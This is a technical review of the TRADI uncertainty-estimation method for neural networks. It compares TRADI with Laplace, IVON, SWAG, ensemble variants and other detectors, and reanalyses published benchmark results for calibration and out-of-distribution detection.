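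Which weight has the larger variance affects how well a method detects unusual inputs. In the regression example, a typical input is (10, 1). With Laplace variances of 0.01 and 1, the variance of the prediction is 10² × 0.01 + 1² × 1 = 2. If input B is ten times its usual size, the variance rises to 101, about fifty times as high. With TRADI variances of 100 and 1, it rises from 10,001 to 10,100, or 1%, if the weights vary independently. In TRADI's sampling they shift together, which makes the rise about 19%, still a small change.

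A deep network is far more complicated than a regression with two weights. Normalisation layers also keep the inputs to each layer at similar sizes, which should make the curvatures less unequal. Comparing TRADI's variances with curvature estimates for a trained network would show how much of the inversion remains.

Laplace needs a curvature matrix that is far too large to store in full for a deep network, so engineers approximate it or apply the method to the last layer alone. In the WideResNet, the last layer has 6,400 weights, whose covariance matrix takes up about 160 megabytes. Last-layer Laplace works on any trained network without retraining, but it treats the weights in all earlier layers as certain.

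### IVON

IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, replaces Adam as the optimiser and fits a Gaussian to each weight during training. It looks for Gaussians whose sampled networks fit the data, with a penalty for departing from the prior. According to the description in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), each weight's variance is

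1 / (λ(h + δ))

where h is again the curvature, δ is a positive constant that reflects the prior, and λ sets how much the data count. With δ = 1, curvatures of 100 and 1 give variances in a ratio of about 1 to 50, in the same order as Laplace. A weight that has no effect on the loss has a curvature of zero, so it keeps the widest variance, 1/(λδ). TRADI's variance for such a weight shrinks towards zero, because its gradient is always zero.

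IVON estimates the loss's curvature from ordinary gradients. It shifts every weight by a random amount, computes the gradient there, and multiplies each weight's shift by its gradient. When the loss curves steeply upwards, a positive shift raises the gradient a lot and a negative shift lowers it a lot, so the product is large on average.

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam in training large networks from scratch, including the language model GPT-2. IVON needed nearly the same amount of computation as Adam and gave better uncertainty estimates. These results weaken the view, common in 2020, that variational inference suits only medium-sized networks.

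### More training and more data

Franchi and colleagues expect TRADI's estimates, unlike MC dropout's, to improve with more training because TRADI uses a Kalman filter. But the Kalman gains level off, so at a constant learning rate new steps replace old ones in the average. Once the gradients have settled, TRADI's variance fluctuates around a fixed level however long training continues.

The variance falls if the engineer lowers the learning rate, or if the network fits its training data so closely that the gradients vanish. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts TRADI's standard deviation to a tenth and the standard deviation of SGD's positions to about a third, although the network has learned nothing new about its data. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that SWAG's spread depends on the learning rate and suggest choosing it with held-out data.

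More data should also reduce the uncertainty. With ten times as many examples, the posterior variance falls to about a tenth. But the gradient noise in a batch of 128 stays roughly the same, so TRADI's variance hardly changes. SWAG has the same weakness, because the formula for SGD's positions doesn't contain the number of examples either.

### The limits of sampling around one solution

TRADI, SWAG, Laplace and IVON each place a single Gaussian around one solution. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute much of the success of deep ensembles to a wider search of weight space. Drawing on work by Fort and colleagues, they explain that separately trained networks end up in regions separated by high loss.

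Separate training runs help because they tend to produce different functions, not just different weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Suppose one network recognizes boats mainly by their hulls and another mainly by the surrounding water. Both do well on ordinary photographs, but they may disagree about a boat on a trailer. Small changes to the first network's weights would probably leave it relying on hulls, so the networks sampled around it would agree with one another.

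On familiar data, sampling around one solution can still work well. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.660 with SWAG, 0.692 with an ensemble of three networks and 0.648 with an ensemble of five. Combining three separate SWAG models lowered the NLL to 0.618. SWAG helped less with unfamiliar images. They trained a network on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and measured how much its uncertainty differed between familiar and unseen classes. The score was 3.31 with SWAG and 3.14 with one ordinary network.

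### Ensembles that share their weights

BatchEnsemble tries to get several different networks from one training run. All its members share a weight matrix W in each layer, and member j multiplies it entry by entry with a simple matrix of its own:

Wⱼ = W ∘ (rⱼsⱼᵀ)

Together, the vectors rⱼ and sⱼ hold one number for each input and each output of the layer. In a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, each member adds only 1,280 numbers to the 409,600 shared weights. The members train at the same time on different parts of each batch.

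Ensemble members that share so much have little room to disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which the members made nearly identical predictions because the shared gradients overwhelmed the small differences between them. Earlier results from the LP-BNN paper are consistent with this. Franchi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the networks' confidence could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUC was 0.954 for BatchEnsemble, 0.960 for one ordinary network and 0.980 for a deep ensemble.

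LP-BNN (Latent Posterior Bayesian Neural Network) adds randomness to BatchEnsemble. In each layer, a small encoder turns a member's vector rⱼ into a Gaussian with a few dimensions. LP-BNN draws a point from this Gaussian, and a decoder turns that point into a slightly altered version of rⱼ. The encoder and decoder train with the rest of the network, so they can learn which entries of the vector should vary together. LP-BNN raised the AUC to 0.969 and trained in 26.5 hours, compared with 52 for the deep ensemble, but its accuracy was 95.0%, below the ordinary network's 96.3%.

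ABNN, which Franchi and other collaborators presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, starts from a trained network. It adds random noise to the normalisation layers and fine-tunes the network for a few epochs. Repeated passes with different noise then give different predictions. Unlike TRADI as published, ABNN doesn't need access to the original training run.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

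In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high for both calibration and OOD detection, and SWAG and MC dropout medium for both. Last-layer Laplace gets medium for calibration and low for OOD detection, and BatchEnsemble gets low for both. These are rough judgements based on studies with different networks and datasets. They also note that the advantage of ensembles narrows once each member is well calibrated.

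Methods that need only one forward pass are now an alternative to sampling. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, for example, checks whether an input's internal features lie in a region where the training data were dense. Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods of this kind highly for OOD detection, although their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

Much of the work they describe for large language models leaves the weights unchanged. One common approach samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and treats disagreement between the groups as uncertainty. Ensembles may also become less useful at this scale. A 2025 study by Kirsch, cited in the survey, found that the epistemic uncertainty of supposedly independent members can collapse as models grow.

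Among the weight-based methods, IVON has been used to fine-tune and merge language models. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) says SWAG's practical applications "remain niche" and gives OOD detection and language models as examples. The LP-BNN paper used TRADI as a baseline, but the survey's comparison tables omit it. They also omit IVON, LP-BNN and ABNN, so the omission alone is weak evidence about TRADI's quality.

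Many engineers now start from a pre-trained network and never see its original training run, which is likely an obstacle for TRADI. Franchi and colleagues left this case to future work because pre-trained weights follow a different distribution from random ones. The derivation above suggests that the starting distribution hardly matters, and that a few hundred more steps of SGD would be enough to compute TRADI's variances. For a model with 7 billion weights, TRADI's means and variances would take up 56 gigabytes, compared with 616 for SWAG with 20 deviations.

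## What the experiments and later retests show

Franchi and colleagues tested TRADI on predicting numbers, classifying images and detecting unfamiliar objects. With small networks, TRADI detected unfamiliar objects almost as well as a deep ensemble. With the large networks used for street scenes, it was barely better than a single ordinary network, and in a second round of tests it was sometimes worse.

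### How the scores work

NLL depends on both accuracy and confidence. In classification, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can make the score much worse. ECE sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about the images in a bin and right about 70% of them, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

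In the OOD tests, low confidence marks an input as unfamiliar. Three metrics measure how well this works:

- AUC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%.
- FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a method wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.
- AUPR averages the precision, meaning the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar, over all thresholds. Guessing gives the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test set.

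For street scenes, each pixel counts as an input. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) introduced two of the benchmarks used for TRADI, StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They found that unfamiliar objects fill only 0.83% of the average BDD Anomaly image, so an AUPR of 6% is well above guessing but still poor in practice. TRADI's FPR95 on BDD Anomaly is 26.9%. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel image with that share of anomalies, this means about 246,000 false alarms, or 97% of all flagged pixels.

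### Regression

The regression tests used nine standard datasets, on subjects such as house prices and concrete strength. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and trained for 40 epochs. Franchi and colleagues split each dataset into 20 parts and tested on each part after training on the rest. The table lists the NLL and its variation across the splits.

| Dataset | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | TRADI |
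|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.46 ± 0.25 | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 2.36 ± 0.17 |
| Concrete Strength | 3.04 ± 0.09 | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 3.03 ± 0.08 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.99 ± 0.09 | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 1.40 ± 0.16 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 ± 0.03 | −1.20 ± 0.02 | −0.98 ± 0.06 |
| Naval Propulsion | −3.80 ± 0.05 | −5.63 ± 0.05 | −2.83 ± 0.24 |
| Power Plant | 2.80 ± 0.05 | 2.79 ± 0.04 | 2.82 ± 0.04 |
| Protein Structure | 2.89 ± 0.01 | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 2.80 ± 0.02 |
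| Wine Quality Red | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 1.55 ± 0.12 | 1.18 ± 0.21 | 1.18 ± 0.39 |

The authors write that TRADI outperforms both MC dropout and the ensemble on prediction error and NLL. The claim about error is correct if ties count, since TRADI has the lowest or joint lowest root mean squared error on all nine datasets. Its clearest gain is on Energy Efficiency, where its error is 1.20, compared with 1.66 for MC dropout and 2.09 for the ensemble.

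The claim about NLL doesn't match the table. TRADI is best on three datasets and ties for best on two. Deep ensembles do best on the other four, and TRADI comes last on two of those, Naval Propulsion and Power Plant. Many of the gaps are too small to matter, but those on Kin8nm and Naval Propulsion are large enough to matter. On Naval Propulsion, the probability density at the true values was, by geometric mean, about 16 times as high for the ensemble as for TRADI.

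Some of TRADI's advantage may come from how the network trained, not from tracking its weights. A network that predicts both a mean μ and a variance s² for a true value y usually trains on the NLL from the start:

loss = (μ − y)² / (2s²) + ½ log s²

Franchi and colleagues instead trained the network in two stages. They first trained it to predict only the mean, using the squared error, then added an output for the variance and fine-tuned the network on the NLL. They found this more stable than learning both at once, especially in the first steps.

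The formula suggests a reason. Suppose an early prediction is off by 4. With a variance of 1, the loss is 8 and the gradient on the mean has a size of 4. Raising the variance to 16 cuts the loss to 1.9 but also cuts the gradient to 0.25, so the mean then improves slowly. Training on squared error first avoids this problem.

The TRADI paper assumes that the two training stages explain part of its results. It doesn't report a deep ensemble trained the same way, which would have separated the effect of the training from that of TRADI.

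### Classification

Franchi and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units for MNIST and WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the deep ensemble had as many networks as TRADI sampled.

| Method | MNIST NLL | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.035 | 98.88% | 0.173 | 95.67% |
| SWAG | 0.041 | 98.78% | 0.110 | 96.41% |
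| TRADI | 0.044 | 98.63% | 0.205 | 95.29% |
| MC dropout | 0.065 | 98.19% | 0.205 | 95.27% |

On MNIST, TRADI's results fall between those of MC dropout and the deep ensemble. The authors draw a similar conclusion for CIFAR-10, but there TRADI only equals MC dropout, with accuracies that differ by two images out of 10,000. SWAG, which also needs a single training run, beat TRADI on both datasets. The comparison leaves out the single trained network, so it doesn't show whether sampling around that network helped.

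### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

TRADI did better at OOD detection, which was its main purpose. Franchi and colleagues ran four tests:

- **MNIST/notMNIST:** A network trained on digits sees 10,000 new digits and 19,000 letters.
- **CamVid:** A small segmentation network, ENet, trains on street scenes without labels for pedestrians, bicycles and cars. These objects stay in the training images, so they are not completely new to the network.
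- **StreetHazards:** A larger network, PSPNet, trains on 5,125 simulated street scenes. The 1,500 test images contain 250 different inserted objects, including animals and furniture.
- **BDD Anomaly:** PSPNet trains on 6,688 real street scenes. Motorcycles and trains appear only in the 361 test images.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | AUPR | FPR95 | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST/notMNIST | MCP baseline | 94.0 | 96.0 | 24.6 | 0.305 | 2m |
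| | Deep ensemble | 97.2 | 98.0 | 9.2 | 0.462 | 31m |
| | TRADI | 96.7 | 97.6 | 11.0 | 0.407 | 2m |
| CamVid | MCP baseline | 75.4 | 10.0 | 65.1 | 0.146 | 30m |
| | Deep ensemble | 79.7 | 13.0 | 55.3 | 0.112 | 5h |
| | TRADI | 79.3 | 12.8 | 57.7 | 0.110 | 41m |
| StreetHazards | MCP baseline | 88.7 | 6.9 | 26.9 | 0.055 | 13h14m |
| | Deep ensemble | 90.0 | 7.2 | 25.4 | 0.051 | 132h19m |
| | TRADI | 89.2 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 0.049 | 15h36m |
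| BDD Anomaly | MCP baseline | 86.0 | 5.4 | 27.7 | 0.159 | 18h08m |
| | Deep ensemble | 87.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 0.170 | 189h40m |
| | TRADI | 86.1 | 5.6 | 26.9 | 0.157 | 21h48m |

In the table, TRADI achieves 84% of the ensemble's AUC improvement over a single network on MNIST/notMNIST and 91% on CamVid, but only 38% on StreetHazards and 10% on BDD Anomaly. TRADI gained the least on the networks that take the most compute, where replacing an ensemble would save the most, though the ensemble didn't gain much on them either.

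SWAG's results show that good predictions on familiar data don't guarantee good OOD detection. SWAG beat TRADI at classifying digits, but its AUC for telling digits from letters was 90.9, below even the MCP baseline's.

Hendrycks and colleagues matched TRADI's AUC on StreetHazards without sampling any networks. Their MaxLogit method uses one ordinary network and takes its highest score before the softmax as the confidence. It had an AUC of 89.3, an AUPR of 10.6 and an FPR95 of 26.5. The comparison is inexact because their PSPNet had a larger encoder, but the encoder probably doesn't explain the result, since their MCP baseline did worse than the one in the TRADI paper. Their BDD Anomaly scores are not comparable because their later version of the dataset also treats bicycles as anomalies.

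### Differences without error bars

On StreetHazards, TRADI's AUC is 0.8 points lower than that of deep ensembles, its AUPR is the same and its FPR95 is 0.1 points better, yet Franchi and colleagues conclude that TRADI outperforms them. Another random seed could easily reverse a difference of 0.1, and the OOD table, unlike the regression table, has no error bars.

The MC dropout result on StreetHazards also looks wrong. The TRADI paper lists an AUC of 69.9 and an FPR95 of 32.0, which are hard to reconcile. An FPR95 of 32.0 guarantees an AUC of at least 0.95 × 0.68, or 64.6%. For the AUC to be only 69.9, MC dropout would have to do about as badly as guessing until it had flagged a third of the familiar pixels, and then suddenly catch nearly all the anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues report the same AUC with an FPR95 of 79.4, so the two figures in the TRADI paper may come from different runs.

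### Is TRADI better calibrated?

Franchi and colleagues also claim that TRADI is better calibrated than the alternatives. It has the lowest ECE on all three street-scene datasets, but only by 0.001 or 0.002. On MNIST/notMNIST, the MCP baseline is clearly better, with an ECE of 0.305 against TRADI's 0.407.

According to a footnote, the ECE figures cover familiar and OOD data together, which changes what they measure. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so every letter presumably counts as a mistake. Since letters make up about two thirds of the test set, accuracy can't exceed 34%. A network that gave every image a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have a perfect ECE, even though it would be equally confident about digits and letters. In the street scenes, unfamiliar pixels are rare, so ECE mostly reflects familiar ones. Separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar data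 would have been more informative.

In Franchi and colleagues' plots for the digits and letters, TRADI is less overconfident than deep ensembles and MC dropout. This agrees with the ECE figures, but the plots omit the single network, which had the best ECE.

### Training cost

The TRADI paper says that the method adds no significant overhead to ordinary training, but its table shows training time rising by 37% on CamVid, 18% on StreetHazards (more than two hours) and 20% on BDD Anomaly.

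Deep ensembles took about 8.5 times as long to train as TRADI on StreetHazards and 8.7 times as long on BDD Anomaly. But the training times suggest that these ensembles had about ten members. An ensemble of two, which the authors didn't test, would have taken about 26 hours to train on StreetHazards and would have been much faster than TRADI at test time.

### Does any random noise work?

Sampling networks near the trained one might help regardless of what TRADI learns about each weight. Franchi and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights and averaging the predictions of several noisy copies.

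On MNIST/notMNIST, random noise lowered FPR95 from 24.6 to 19.2, and TRADI lowered it to 11.0. On CamVid, random noise lowered it from 65.1 to 62.6, and TRADI lowered it to 57.7. Random noise alone therefore gave more than a third of TRADI's improvement in both cases.

The other two results are more informative about the amount of noise. On StreetHazards, the noisy copies had an AUC of 57.1, far below the single network's 88.7, so the noise badly damaged the network. On BDD Anomaly, their AUC and FPR95 were identical to the single network's, which suggests that the noise was too weak to matter. The authors don't report how much noise they added or whether they tuned the amount. A stricter control would keep TRADI's sampling formula but shuffle the tracked variances among the weights in each layer. If this made no difference, the overall amount of noise would matter, but not how much each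 weight received.

### Comparisons that reuse the original scores

Later papers that include TRADI in their tables don't always contain new evidence about it. *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2020) proposes another method and compares it with TRADI. OVNNI trains one ordinary classifier and, for each class, a separate network that distinguishes that class from all the others. It then multiplies the two networks' probabilities for that class. If the ordinary classifier gives an image of a letter a 95% probability of being a 3, but the network for 3s gives it 10%, the combined score is 9.5%.

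OVNNI beat TRADI in all four OOD tests. On CamVid, it had an AUC of 96.1 and an AUPR of 61.2, compared with 79.3 and 12.8 for TRADI. The AUC gap was smaller on BDD Anomaly, where OVNNI scored 87.2 and TRADI scored 86.1. OVNNI requires a lot of computation because the number of networks grows with the number of classes.

The OVNNI paper reports the same OOD scores as the TRADI paper for TRADI, deep ensembles, MC dropout and the MCP baseline. It adds a test on CIFAR-10 but leaves out TRADI, which would have needed a new run.

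*Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2021) also appears to have copied TRADI's scores. Its method, DiCNet, trains a second network to reproduce the internal features of a segmentation network on familiar scenes. The two networks' features differ on an unfamiliar object, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. DiCNet reached an FPR95 of 18.0 on StreetHazards and 18.2 on BDD Anomaly, compared with 25.3 and 26.9 for TRADI.

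### A new test with a different network

A 2020 paper from the same group tested TRADI again alongside LP-BNN, a method that adds randomness to BatchEnsemble. The new tests averaged results over three random seeds and replaced PSPNet with another segmentation network, DeepLabv3+. PSPNet already combines predictions from several image scales, which acts like a small ensemble and can hide the effect of an uncertainty method.

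Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, including Franchi and Bursuc, reprinted these scores and added newer methods in *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (2023). In the table, mIoU measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes; higher is better.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | AUPR | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | MCP baseline | 86.60 | 6.91 | 35.74 | 53.90 |
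| | TRADI | 87.39 | 6.93 | 38.26 | 52.46 |
| | Deep ensemble | 87.94 | 8.32 | 30.29 | 55.59 |
| | ObsNet | 94.96 | 10.58 | 16.74 | 53.90 |
| | ObsNet + Robusta | 96.27 | 15.60 | 14.81 | 53.90 |
| BDD Anomaly | MCP baseline | 85.15 | 4.50 | 28.78 | 47.63 |
| | TRADI | 84.80 | 4.54 | 36.87 | 44.26 |
| | Deep ensemble | 84.80 | 5.24 | 28.55 | 51.07 |
| | ObsNet | 87.66 | 1.01 | 19.50 | 47.63 |
| | ObsNet + Robusta | 96.86 | 5.53 | 14.51 | 47.63 |

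TRADI's FPR95 was worse than the single network's on both datasets, by 2.5 points on StreetHazards and 8.1 on BDD Anomaly. Its segmentation was also worse, while the deep ensemble's was better. The runs for LP-BNN also measured ECE. On both datasets, TRADI's ECE was slightly better than the single network's but worse than the deep ensemble's, which contradicts the original claim that TRADI was better calibrated than ensembles.

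A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because TRADI's developers ran the test themselves. The amount of noise might explain the result, since TRADI's spread depends on the learning rate and the filter's noise settings, and values that suit PSPNet may be wrong for DeepLabv3+.

ObsNet is a separate network that learns to detect the segmentation network's mistakes. Hariat and colleagues used Robusta to generate artificial street scenes with out-of-place objects, then trained ObsNet on them. ObsNet needs only one pass per image and had far fewer false alarms than TRADI at the 95% threshold. Its weak point is AUPR on BDD Anomaly, which was only 1.01 without Robusta, so the pixels it gave the highest anomaly scores were mostly ordinary ones.

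### Newer benchmarks

Recent work on road anomalies often uses different datasets from TRADI's. *AD4AD* (2026) criticizes both of TRADI's larger benchmarks. It describes some StreetHazards objects as unrealistic and irrelevantly placed, and the anomaly classes in BDD Anomaly as unsuitable. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead compares methods on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly.

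Specialized detectors now do very well on these datasets. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.06% on the part of Fishyscapes with real lost objects, compared with 10.36% for the MCP baseline. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks the same detector first on a 60-image version of RoadAnomaly, with an FPR95 of 2.11%. On a 100-image version, Hariat and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 91.1% for a deep ensemble and 72.1% for the MCP baseline, so an ensemble can do worse than a single network on real road hazards.

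Lafage and colleagues compared several kinds of ensemble on MUAD, a simulated driving dataset, with four networks in each. Deep ensembles had the best AUC at 84.0, compared with 83.4 for BatchEnsemble and 81.3 for a single network. They cite TRADI but don't list it among the methods in their software library, which include SWAG and LP-BNN.
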